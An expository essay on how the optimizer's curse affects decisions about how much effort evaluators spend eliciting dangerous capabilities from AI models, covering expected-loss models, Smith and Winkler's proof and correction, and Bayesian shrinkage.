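# The Optimizer's Curse in Deciding How Hard to Test AI for Dangerous Capabilities

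## The decision: how much effort to spend looking for a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. AI developers and some government bodies run these tests on new models, mostly before release, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. A high score is fairly strong evidence that the model has the capability. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the capability or the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. Trying harder takes time and money, and there is always something else to try, so at some point the testers have to stop and conclude that the capability is absent.

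An evaluator can decide when to stop looking by estimating the expected loss at each level of effort and choosing the level with the lowest estimate. Errors in the estimates make the chosen level look better than it is, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. This raises the question of whether an evaluator with poor estimates would do better to apply a safety margin fixed in advance.

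### How a test can miss a capability

Evaluators can't safely test a model by having it help an amateur build a real bioweapon, so they use proxy tasks, on which they believe performance correlates with the capability they care about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes four forms: multiple-choice questions, open questions that a human grades, tasks the model carries out itself using software tools, and trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help. The evaluator then compares the result with a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly improve somebody's ability to cause severe harm.

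*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a decision-maker who worries about software developers who work at critical infrastructure and have no background in cybersecurity. The decision-maker might then set the threshold at a model whose code can spread from one machine to others inside the network and do damage 10% of the time.

Suppose the evaluator gives the model one plain instruction, no tools and a short time limit, and it fails. That result says little about what a determined insider could get out of the same model with a month of tinkering. *Capability elicitation* is the work done to bring out the best performance a model can give on a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for such risks, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques:

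- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split up the task
- access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- many candidate answers, from which the evaluator keeps the best
- a scaffold, meaning a program around the model that guides it through repeated attempts
- several copies of the model that criticise one another

Evaluators also fine-tune models (train them further on chosen examples), both to make them better at the task and to undo the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. Effort therefore includes weeks of staff time, computing time for fine-tuning, and tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for.

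These techniques can improve performance a great deal. AISI cites research in which they helped as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. The DeepMind paper cites a 2024 project that used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to raise performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, observed that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them, a point *Frontier Lag* (2026) takes up. Extra effort can also make almost no difference. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely raised one model's success rate on a set of hacking problems.

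The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test has shown a model can do and what the model could do with more elicitation. A *missed capability* is a dangerous capability in this gap, meaning that the model has it but the test did not show it.

The DeepMind paper concedes that some way of improving the model's performance will always remain, so elicitation has no natural end. It considers a conservative rule, to put in more effort than an attacker would, but finds it probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It concludes that the right amount "remains an open question". *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the large AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is more definite. It advises evaluators to calibrate effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. That is sensible, but evaluators then have to estimate those adversaries' resources.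 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' safety policies, credited one policy with tying elicitation to attackers' resources but said it should describe those resources in more detail.

### The decision in symbols

Matching the adversary also leaves out what the testing costs. An expected-loss model puts the cost and the risk in one formula, adding the cost of testing to the probability-weighted harm of a missed capability:

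J(e) = ce + A·m(e)

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| e | elicitation effort, in one common unit such as staff weeks | the evaluator chooses it |
| c | cost of one unit of effort | measurement |
| p | probability, before the test, that the model has the capability | forecast |
| L | loss if the test misses a capability that is there | mostly guesswork |
| A = pL | expected loss with no test at all | forecast times guess |
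| m(e) | probability that effort e fails to show a capability the model has | partly measurement, mostly forecast |

Finding a capability doesn't make it harmless, so L is the harm it would cause if nobody noticed it, minus the harm it would still cause if the developer found it and added safeguards.

More effort raises the first term of J and lowers the second. Suppose a staff week costs $50,000, the model has a 5% chance of having the capability, and missing it would cost $100 million, so A is $5 million. If a fifth week of work would cut the miss probability from 20% to 17%, it would avert an expected loss of $150,000 for $50,000, and the evaluator should do it. Later weeks reduce the miss probability by less. Once another week would cut it by only one percentage point, the expected loss averted is $50,000, which equals the week's cost, and any work beyond that costs more than it saves.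 The best effort is the level at which one more unit costs as much as the expected loss it averts, or c = −A·m′(e), where m′(e) is the rate at which the miss probability changes with effort.

(This assumes that returns diminish steadily. If ten weeks of dull results would end with a tool that suddenly unlocks the capability, an evaluator who watches only the next week will stop too early, and has to compare J over the whole range.)

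How long to keep testing depends heavily on A. If the loss were $1 billion instead of $100 million, with the other numbers unchanged, testing would be worth continuing until a week's work cut the miss probability by only a tenth of a percentage point. The Frontier Model Forum observes that missing a harmful capability carries greater consequences than additional testing. That is surely right, and it is a reason to put in a lot of effort, but the stopping point depends on how much greater the consequences are and on how fast m(e) falls.

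### What the evaluator knows about each input

The cost c is the easiest term to estimate, because evaluators have payrolls and token bills. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that a single task in some benchmarks uses hundreds of US dollars' worth of tokens. Delay also counts toward c, but is harder to put a price on. The Frontier Model Forum says that testing a model near a threshold of concern usually takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings call for it.

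Evaluators mostly can't measure the miss probability m(e). They can plot a model's score against the tokens it has used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for up to 12 models. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has found only part of what the model can do. A flat curve may reflect a real limit or a poor set-up, and neither shape gives a probability. To measure m(e) directly, evaluators would need a set of models known to have the capability, and would count how often a test of a given effort fails to show it. For a new model, they have to extrapolate from older ones. The Frontier Model Forum thinks this may work for incremental improvements but expects larger jumps to need more extensive experiments. It also warns that outsiders keep inventing techniques after release, so a model may show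 a capability months later that no one could elicit at launch.

The probability p is also a forecast, usually based on the scores of earlier models and how much stronger the new one seems. L is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how many people would misuse the capability, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. The Frontier Model Forum reports that there is no consensus on how to turn even the most realistic tests into estimates of real-world risk, and that doing so takes a lot of judgement. An evaluator could easily be wrong about L by a factor of ten, and all of that error goes into A.

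A *crude loss model* is an expected-loss model whose inputs may be wrong by large factors or whose form may be wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could currently have any other kind for dangerous capabilities.

### Optimizing, or setting a margin

An evaluator who accepts the formula can fill in the best available estimates, treat them as true, and choose the effort that minimizes J. Statisticians call this the *plug-in rule*. The amount of testing then depends on how dangerous each model seems and how hard its capabilities seem to elicit.

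The alternative is a *fixed margin*, an allowance set in advance and applied alike to every model. It comes in three forms:

- **Fixed effort** is the same amount of elicitation for every model, whatever its estimated loss. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, capped every model at 10 million tokens per attempt on one benchmark of command-line tasks (for the sake of comparison, not as a safety rule).
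- **An effort margin** is a set amount of elicitation added to what the plug-in rule recommends: the formula gives six staff weeks, and the evaluator always adds two.
- **A score margin** is a set gap below the danger threshold within which a model is treated as dangerous: the threshold is 50% of tasks solved, and safeguards apply from 40%.

An effort margin still relies on the formula, so any errors in the inputs carry over, and the margin then shifts the effort in one direction. Fixed effort requires no estimate of loss for the particular model, although whoever set the level must have had some view of what was at stake. A score margin changes what the evaluator concludes from the result without changing the effort.

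The score margin can also cause false alarms. Gekker and colleagues point out that an overly strict evaluation can put needless restrictions on a model and can undermine the tests' credibility when a real danger appears. J(e) counts only the cost of testing and the harm of missing a dangerous capability, so anyone comparing a score margin with the other rules has to add a term for false alarms.

### The optimizer's curse

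An *estimate* is a figure that someone works out from incomplete information because they cannot observe the true value. *Noise* is the part of the estimate's error that comes from chance and would differ if they repeated the work. An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors would average zero over many repetitions. A *prior* is what the evaluator believed about the quantity before seeing the estimate, written as a probability for each possible value.

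The optimizer's curse arises because an evaluator who picks the level of effort with the lowest estimated loss tends to pick one whose loss was underestimated. The true loss of that level is therefore higher on average than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that the resulting disappointment can be substantial. The paper recommended a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a prior. In the simplest cases this correction is *shrinkage*, in which the evaluator moves a noisy estimate toward the prior's average, and moves it further when the noise is greater.

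The curse concerns *overstatement*, the gap between the chosen option's estimated loss and its true loss. Evaluators should care more about *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available. An evaluator can badly misjudge the loss and still pick the right number of weeks. The curse alone also doesn't imply that the chosen effort is too small, which an argument for adding a margin would have to establish.

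### What evidence there is

Nobody appears to have measured the optimizer's curse in real decisions about elicitation effort. The closest formal work, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), models how well a set of tests tracks the danger of AI systems over time, and it lists a complete case study among its open questions. The argument that the curse affects these decisions therefore has to draw on theorems about choosing among noisy estimates, simulations, other fields' experience with fixed safety rules, the rules evaluators have written for themselves, and measurements of the curse in related parts of AI evaluation.

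Related measurements leave little doubt that the optimizer's curse occurs when people pick the best of several scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 14 benchmarks on which many models compete and estimated that luck had inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that when developers tune a prompt and report its score on the same questions, the score can be inflated enough to change which system looks worth deploying. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a language model wrote four new versions of an instruction in each round, and the experimenters kept the one that scored best. The share of the measured gain that remained on fresh questions was about what a statistical model of the noise implied. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really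 Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) calls the same problem the "optimizer's curse" and gives it as a reason for repeated trials and error bars.

It is less clear how far this applies to choosing a level of effort. The noise on a leaderboard comes mainly from the limited number of questions, and an experimenter can calculate its size. The errors in p and L come from judgement, and adding questions won't reveal how large they are. Each model on a leaderboard also has its own random error, but a mistake about A affects the estimated loss at every level of effort together and pushes the choice toward too much testing or too little.

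Some evidence also suggests that optimizing can beat a fixed rule by a wide margin when the inputs are good. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of allocating 50 trials among 70 customer-service scenarios for an airline. Spreading the trials evenly recovered 25% of the failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found, weighted by their impact. A policy that favoured scenarios with a high expected impact recovered 86%, though its advantage shrank as the budget grew. The experiment tested how to allocate a given budget, which is an easier question than how large the budget should be. The policy also needed a fixed impact score for each failure in advance, which for a dangerous capability would mean already knowing L.

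## Theorems: why the best-looking option is overvalued

The optimizer's curse has a short proof that assumes very little. An evaluator choosing among several elicitation plans estimates what each is worth, meaning the expected loss it averts minus its cost, and picks the plan with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler proved that the chosen plan is, on average, worth less than estimated, even when nobody has been careless or overoptimistic. Unlike the better-known winner's curse, which oil companies ran into when they bid against one another for drilling leases, the optimizer's curse doesn't require competition.

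### The proof

Smith and Winkler define an option's "true value" as what an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real analysis might be a $50,000 consulting project on a question that would cost millions to answer properly, so some error is normal. Here μ is a plan's true value and V is its estimate. Because the estimates are unbiased, each V equals its own μ on average.

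Call the plan with the highest estimate "pick" and the plan with the highest true value "best". Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the proof as two comparisons:

V(pick) − μ(pick) ≥ V(pick) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The left-hand inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than the best one, and the right-hand inequality holds because no plan has a higher estimate than the pick. The best plan is the same in every repetition, so its error, on the far right, averages zero over many repetitions. The overstatement, on the far left, is at least as large every time, so its average cannot be below zero. That average is zero only if the best plan also gets the highest estimate every time.

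Unbiased estimates can produce a biased result because the evaluator picks the plan with the best estimate, and a plan is more likely to rank first when its error is favourable. An unbiased estimate is guaranteed to be right on average only for a plan that the evaluator names before seeing the estimates.

The evaluator may never notice that the chosen plan was overvalued. Nobody observes a plan's true value, only what happens afterwards, and after most tests nothing happens. The disappointment would show up only as an average over many decisions.

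### Three elicitation plans

Suppose the evaluator has three plans that are in fact worth the same: give the model more software tools, fine-tune it, or let it make more attempts. The estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. Smith and Winkler found that the highest of the three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. This overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation is $200,000, the plan with the highest estimate will on average be worth $170,000 less than its estimate.

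Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so all three are too low only one time in eight. The highest estimate is above the truth the other seven times.

The expected disappointment grows with the number of plans, though each extra plan adds less than the one before. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two plans, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

Smith and Winkler describe equal true values as, in a sense, the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate the options. They also worked out what happens when the three true values are evenly spaced. Their original figures for this case were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them after a reader pointed out the error:

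| Distance between neighbouring plans, in standard deviations of noise | Chance of picking the best plan | Overstatement as first printed | Overstatement as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The overstatement still shrinks as the plans move apart, but much more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. With plans one standard deviation apart it is 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations the evaluator picks the right plan 92% of the time and still overstates its value by 0.21, four times the figure first printed. (Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reproduce the old column, so readers may well come across it.)

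### The same result for losses

The evaluator in this decision minimizes a loss J(e), so the signs flip. Researchers in stochastic programming, the study of optimizing when some inputs are random, had proved the key step before Smith and Winkler named the curse. In *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*, Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) considered planners who can't compute the average cost of each decision exactly. In one of their test problems, a freight company must position its trucks at the start of the day before it knows the demand. The planner draws a sample of possible demands and picks the positions that are cheapest on that sample.

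Write Ĵ(e) for an unbiased estimate of J(e), and E for the average over many repetitions. The proof takes two lines:

min Ĵ ≤ Ĵ(e) for every level of effort e

E[min Ĵ] ≤ E[Ĵ(e)] = J(e) for every e, and therefore E[min Ĵ] ≤ min J

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a minimum is never more than the minimum of the averages. Mak and colleagues note that the result holds for any unbiased estimator, and that the cost function doesn't have to be smooth or have a single low point. So it covers an evaluator who can schedule work only in whole weeks, or who faces a tool that suddenly unlocks a capability in week ten. They also proved that the bias never grows, on average, as the sample gets larger. Their intuition is that a planner who optimizes against a sample has inside information about it and exploits that information.

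On average, the estimated loss of the chosen effort is at or below the lowest true loss available. The true loss of that effort can't be lower than this minimum, so on average the estimate is at or below the true loss.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, show the gap in an investment problem with 40 assets and 100 past observations. When they judged portfolios on the same observations they had used to choose them, the estimated loss was too low. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses a portfolio on four fifths of the data and scores it on the rest, made the loss look too high because each portfolio was chosen from less data. They propose a formula that estimates the bias and subtracts it. In this problem, the corrected estimate tracked the true loss closely enough to find the best setting.

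### Errors that the options share

The figure of 0.85 depends on the errors being independent. Smith and Winkler show how much this matters with an example of two equally valuable plans, where each estimate is equally likely to be $100,000 too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the evaluator overstates the chosen plan's value by $50,000 on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overstatement is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always $100,000 too high, and the evaluator always picks that plan.

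Only the part of the error that differs between plans contributes to the curse. An error that adds the same amount to every estimate doesn't change which plan comes first, and because it averages zero, it doesn't inflate the highest estimate on average. For three equal plans, the overstatement falls from 0.85 standard deviations when the errors are independent to 0.27 when they have a correlation of 0.9.

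Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation to be common. Different ways of developing an oil field, for instance, all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. Elicitation plans likewise all depend on A, the expected loss with no test. Most of the uncertainty is in A, so one might hope that this shared dependence eliminates the curse.

An error in A changes the plans' estimated losses by different amounts because the formula multiplies A by the miss probability m(e). Overestimating A by $1 million adds $200,000 to the estimated loss of a test that misses the capability 20% of the time, but only $100,000 to that of a test that misses it 10% of the time. Suppose a short test costs $100,000 and has a 20% miss probability, while a long test costs $400,000 and has a 10% one. The true A is $5 million, and the evaluator's forecast is either $1 million or $9 million with equal probability,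 so it is unbiased.

| Value of A | Loss with the short test | Loss with the long test | Test with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million (true) | $1.1 million | $0.9 million | long |
| $1 million (low forecast) | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | short |
| $9 million (high forecast) | $1.9 million | $1.3 million | long |

With the low forecast, the evaluator chooses the short test and expects to lose $0.3 million, but the true figure is $1.1 million. With the high forecast, the evaluator chooses the long test and expects to lose $1.3 million, but the true figure is $0.9 million. On average, the estimated loss is $0.8 million and the true loss is $1.0 million, so a single error shared by both plans makes the chosen plan look $0.2 million better than it is. A shared error would be harmless if it concerned a cost that is the same under every plan, such as the cost of building the test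 environment.

### Overstatement and regret

In the same example, the evaluator's average regret is smaller than the overstatement. The long test is the better choice, but the evaluator fails to choose it half the time and loses $0.2 million each time, so the average regret is $0.1 million.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the general relation. They study experiments in which a company tries out several versions of something on randomly chosen customers and then adopts the version that did best. For losses, their identity reads:

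overstatement = regret + (lowest true loss − lowest estimated loss)

The $0.2 million in the example is $0.1 million of regret plus the $0.1 million by which the lowest estimated loss is, on average, below the lowest true loss. Regret depends only on which option the decision-maker picks.

The clearest case is the choice among three equally good elicitation plans. The evaluator overestimates the chosen plan by 0.85 standard deviations on average, but loses nothing by choosing it because the other two are just as good. Learning about the curse would give the evaluator a reason to distrust the forecast, but not to change the plan.

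Smith and Winkler's table shows how the overstatement and the regret change as the plans move further apart. Smith and Winkler attribute their mistake to the simulation model without saying what went wrong in it, but the withdrawn figures match, to within about a hundredth, the gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best plan. By Berman and colleagues' identity, the difference between the two columns is therefore the regret. It is zero when the plans are equal, rises to about a third of a standard deviation when they are a little under one standard deviation apart, and falls to 0.16 at two. The overstatement is largest when the plans are equal, where the regret is zero. The regret is small at both ends of the range because choosing the wrong plan loses little when the plans are close and rarely happens when they are far apart.

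Berman and colleagues compared several methods of dealing with the curse in simulated experiments with different effect sizes, and found none that was best for every purpose. Where the options truly differed, the plug-in rule had the lowest regret, because it uses all the data to work out which option is best. For an unbiased estimate of the winner's value, they recommend cross-fitting (choosing on one part of the data and estimating on another) unless the differences are large. An evaluator who wants to report an unbiased estimate of expected loss may therefore need a different method from one who only wants to choose the right number of weeks.

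That only weakly supports the plug-in rule here, because the simulations included ordinary sampling error but no errors of judgement like those in A.

### The value of another round of testing

An evaluator can decide after each round of testing whether another is worth running, rather than fixing the number of weeks at the start. Decision analysts answer this kind of question by computing the *expected value of information*, which is the average payoff from deciding after the new information arrives minus the payoff from deciding now. Health economists use it to judge which medical studies to fund.

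The usual computation simulates many possible study results. For each result, it estimates every option's payoff from a further set of simulated cases and keeps the highest estimate. It then averages these highest estimates. Keeping the highest of several noisy estimates introduces the optimizer's curse here too. Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues (2007), in *Calculating partial expected value of perfect information via Monte Carlo sampling algorithms*, warned that small samples bias the answer for this reason.

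Oakley, Brennan and colleagues (2010), in *Simulation Sample Sizes for Monte Carlo Partial EVPI Calculations*, measured the bias in a hypothetical choice between two drugs. Learning exactly what share of patients respond to one of the drugs was worth about $199 per patient. With only ten simulated cases behind each payoff estimate, the computed value was more than double that, about $204 too high. With 500 cases, the bias fell to about $3. Simulating more possible study results doesn't reduce the bias, because it comes from the number of cases behind each estimate.

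Analysts can't always run enough cases. Oakley and colleagues also looked at a model of multiple sclerosis treatments that took seven seconds per run. Estimating the value of information about just one of its 128 uncertain inputs, with 10,000 samples at both levels, would have taken about 22 years.

The bias can also be downward, because the analyst subtracts the estimated payoff from deciding now, which is itself the highest of several estimates and so can be too high. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) points out that the standard estimate of the value of learning everything is too low on average, and that the direction of the bias is difficult to determine for the value of learning only some of the inputs. Oakley and colleagues get a clear upward bias because they assume enough samples to estimate the payoff from deciding now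 precisely.

Where the upward bias occurs, it makes another week of elicitation look more valuable than it is. An evaluator who relied on such a computation would tend to test for too long. An effort margin guards against the opposite error, stopping too early.

### Pass marks

The problem also arises when evaluators compare a single model's score with a threshold instead of ranking several options. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate clears a threshold. ("Satisficing" means settling for an option that is good enough.) Marks considers this the most general of the curses because it requires neither rival bidders nor a set of options.

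On a test for a dangerous capability, a low score is the good result. Suppose the true capability of new models varies around an average of zero with a standard deviation of one, and the test adds independent noise of the same size. A model passes if it scores below zero. The models that pass have an average score of −1.13, but their average true capability is higher, at −0.56.

Capability and noise vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one, so scores that add the two have a standard deviation of 1.41. The lower half of a bell curve lies on average 0.80 standard deviations below the middle, which for these scores is 0.80 × 1.41 = 1.13. Capability and noise contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so half of that 1.13 reflects lower capability and half is luck. A quarter of the models that pass have a true capability above the mark.

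A score margin makes passing models less likely to be dangerous, but it doesn't remove the curse. If the evaluator lowers the pass mark to −1 and leaves the danger threshold at zero, the share of passing models that are truly above the threshold drops from 25% to about 12%. The drawback is that only 24% of models pass instead of half. The gap between the average score and the average true capability of the passing models also grows, from 0.56 to 0.92. The stricter rule lets through fewer dangerous models despite this larger gap, so the size of the curse is a poor guide to which rule is better.

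Real tests probably do worse than this, because weak elicitation lowers a model's score and seldom raises it. The models that pass will therefore be more capable than a calculation that assumes symmetric errors implies.

### Estimates that are wrong on average

Apart from that last point, the results above, including the direction of the overstatement, depend on unbiased estimates, which a crude loss model is unlikely to provide. Even errors that look balanced can cause bias. If an evaluator is equally likely to put L ten times too high or ten times too low, the average estimate is about five times the true value. The estimated losses would then be far too high on average, possibly even for the option with the lowest estimate. Habitually underestimating L would instead make the curse worse.

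A formula with the wrong shape can cause the same disappointment even without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a decision-maker chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1. If the best level is 0.8 and yields an outcome of 100, optimizing the fitted model gives a level where the predicted outcome is 90 and the true outcome is zero. A model that fits the existing data well can still fail this way, because optimizing moves the decision to a region where the fit is much worse. An evaluator runs this risk when the formula for m(e) comes from tests lasting a few weeks and the estimated loss is lowest at an untried level of effort.

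## Tests of the correction: Bayesian shrinkage and its limits

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as evidence about an option's true value. The decision-maker writes down a prior, combines it with the estimate by Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence), and ranks the options by the *posterior mean*, which is the average true value given the prior and the estimate. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called this solution "rather straightforward". The algebra is straightforward, but finding a prior that deserves much trust is harder, and the ranking depends more on the prior when the estimates are noisier.

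### The formula

Suppose the true values of elicitation plans follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). That curve is the prior. A plan's estimate V equals its true value μ plus noise, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of any particular μ, given V, is proportional to how common that μ is under the prior times how likely it is to produce V. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of this product is

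−(μ − m)²/2τ² − (V − μ)²/2σ²

This is a quadratic in μ, so the posterior is another bell curve and its mean lies at its peak. At the peak the slope is zero, which means that (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the shrinkage formula:

posterior mean = m + B(V − m), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

B is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between plans. With little noise, B is close to 1 and the correction barely changes the estimate. As noise increases, B falls toward 0, where the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

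Suppose three plans have true values with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their estimates have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of the three averages 1.20. The plan with the highest estimate has a true value of only 0.60 on average. Because B is one half, shrinkage lowers the average highest estimate to 0.60, which removes the overstatement.

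Halving all three estimates leaves them in the same order, so the evaluator picks the same plan as before and the regret remains. The best of the three plans is worth 0.85 on average, and the evaluator loses 0.25 of that by sometimes picking the wrong one.

The formula can undo the effect of picking a winner even though it contains no term for the number of plans. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Whether an option wins depends only on the estimates. Among all cases with the same estimates, selection therefore keeps overestimates and underestimates in their original proportions, so the average true value does not change. In the algebra, selection multiplies the top and bottom of Bayes' rule by the same factor, which cancels.

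The proof requires each option to have its own true value, drawn from the prior. It doesn't cover someone who tests a single plan many times and keeps only the runs that came out well. Those runs all share one true value and differ only in noise, so the analyst has to model the selection explicitly.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all the options have the same prior and noise, and their errors are independent, shrinkage cannot change their ranking. They share the same m and the same positive B, so a higher estimate always gives a higher posterior mean. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others.

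Suppose an evaluator is comparing a new fine-tuning method with a familiar set of software tools. The prior for each has a mean of $0 and a standard deviation of $500,000.

| Plan | Estimate | Standard deviation of noise | B | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning method | 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Familiar tools | 6 | 2 | 0.86 | 5.2 |

The fine-tuning method ranks first under the plug-in rule, but the tools rank first after shrinkage. The fine-tuning method would have needed an estimate of about 26 to stay ahead.

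Here the correction improves the decision as well as the forecast. Over many pairs of plans with this prior and these two noise levels, an evaluator who chooses by the raw estimates falls short of the better plan by 1.21 on average, compared with 0.77 for one who chooses by the shrunk estimates.

(Estimated losses at different levels of effort also differ in noise, but they share the error in A, so an evaluator would have to shrink A itself and then recompute the losses.)

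### Learning the prior from other decisions

A comment under Muehlhauser's article describes a puzzle about ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labelled 50. The commenter labelled each of the other nine by adding the difference between two simulated 20-sided dice rolls to the true number of coins, which gave 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine held 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box labelled 60 because its number was the highest would have got five fewer coins than the first box held.

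A player who has no idea how many coins such boxes usually hold can get a rough prior from the labels. The nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between boxes. B is therefore 5/71.5, or 0.07. The 60 shrinks to 49.4, so the player takes the box with 50.

This is a simple *hierarchical model*, in which the true values come from a common distribution whose mean and spread the analyst estimates from the whole group. Statisticians call it *empirical Bayes* when the analyst uses a single best estimate for each, as the player did. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) recalls on his blog that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu arrived at a hierarchical correction independently of Smith and Winkler, in a 2007 paper on decision trees with a choice at each of many branches.

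The player was a little lucky, though, because nine labels are too few to estimate a variance precisely. The conventional 95% range for the total variance is about 33 to 262, so B could be anywhere from 0 to 0.75. The box marked 60 becomes the better choice once B exceeds 0.13.

Estimates of the prior variance improve slowly with more data. When real differences and noise contribute equally to the spread, with ten past estimates the standard error of the prior variance is nearly as large as the variance itself. With 167 past estimates, it falls to about a fifth of the variance. Berman and colleagues also warn about estimating the prior variance in experiments with few options. In their two-option version, the estimated prior variance is zero whenever the two results differ by less than the noise would typically produce, and the formula then treats the options as identical.

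The method also works only if the evaluator knows the size of the noise, which is hard to estimate from a few past decisions. The player could subtract 66.5 because the probabilities of dice rolls are known. An evaluator who looks back at ten forecasts of L, the loss from a missed capability, can see how much the forecasts vary but not how much of that variation is error, because the true losses are rarely known. If all ten forecasts were too low for the same reason, their average would be too low as well, and the evaluator could not tell from the data.

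An evaluator who underestimates the noise shrinks the estimates too little and removes only part of the curse. Suppose again that three plans have true values with a standard deviation of 1, but that the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the evaluator believes it is 1. The highest estimate averages 1.89. The evaluator shrinks it by half, to 0.95, but the plan's true value averages only 0.38. Shrinking helps, but the remaining overstatement of 0.57 is almost as large as the overstatement before shrinking in the original example.

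### Simulated and real experiments

Large internet companies have the record of past decisions that evaluators lack. They run thousands of A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, and launch the versions that do well. The launched versions tend to fall short of their test results. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested two kinds of shrinkage as a remedy.

*Global shrinkage* is the formula above, with one prior variance for every experiment. The analyst learns that variance from a curated set of earlier experiments, by choosing the value that makes their results most probable. *Hybrid shrinkage*, the team's own method, adjusts the prior variance for each experiment. With a prior mean of 0, it replaces the learned variance τ² with (V² + τ²)/4, where V is the experiment's estimate. This shrinks small estimates more than global shrinkage does, and very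 large ones hardly at all. If the prior and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, global shrinkage turns estimates of 1 and 10 into 0.5 and 5, while hybrid shrinkage turns them into 0.33 and 9.6.

In the simulations, the team drew true effects from a bell curve, added noise, and kept only the experiments whose results passed a standard significance test. When the prior was correct, the uncorrected estimates for the kept experiments were too high on average across 10,000 simulated experiments, but the global shrinkage estimates were not, however strict the test. Adding more noise increased the error of the uncorrected estimates, and their 90% intervals contained the true effect less often. Global shrinkage remained the best available method at every noise level. Hybrid shrinkage got worse as noise increased, but more slowly than the uncorrected estimates did.

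The team then gave the methods priors that were wrong in three ways. The results below concern average bias and squared error.

| What the prior got wrong | Global shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| The prior mean was 0 but the true mean was higher | Best when the true mean was close to 0, worse and worse as it rose | Beat no correction throughout |
| Extreme effects were more common than in a bell curve | Worse than no correction in the extreme case | Beat no correction throughout |
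| Selection also used a second outcome, which the analysis ignored | Shrank too far when the two outcomes were highly correlated, but still beat no correction | Beat no correction; less bias than global shrinkage at high correlation, but more squared error |

An evaluator could easily make the third mistake. A manager might choose an elicitation plan partly for its estimated value and partly because it fits the release schedule, and then correct that estimate as if value had been the only criterion.

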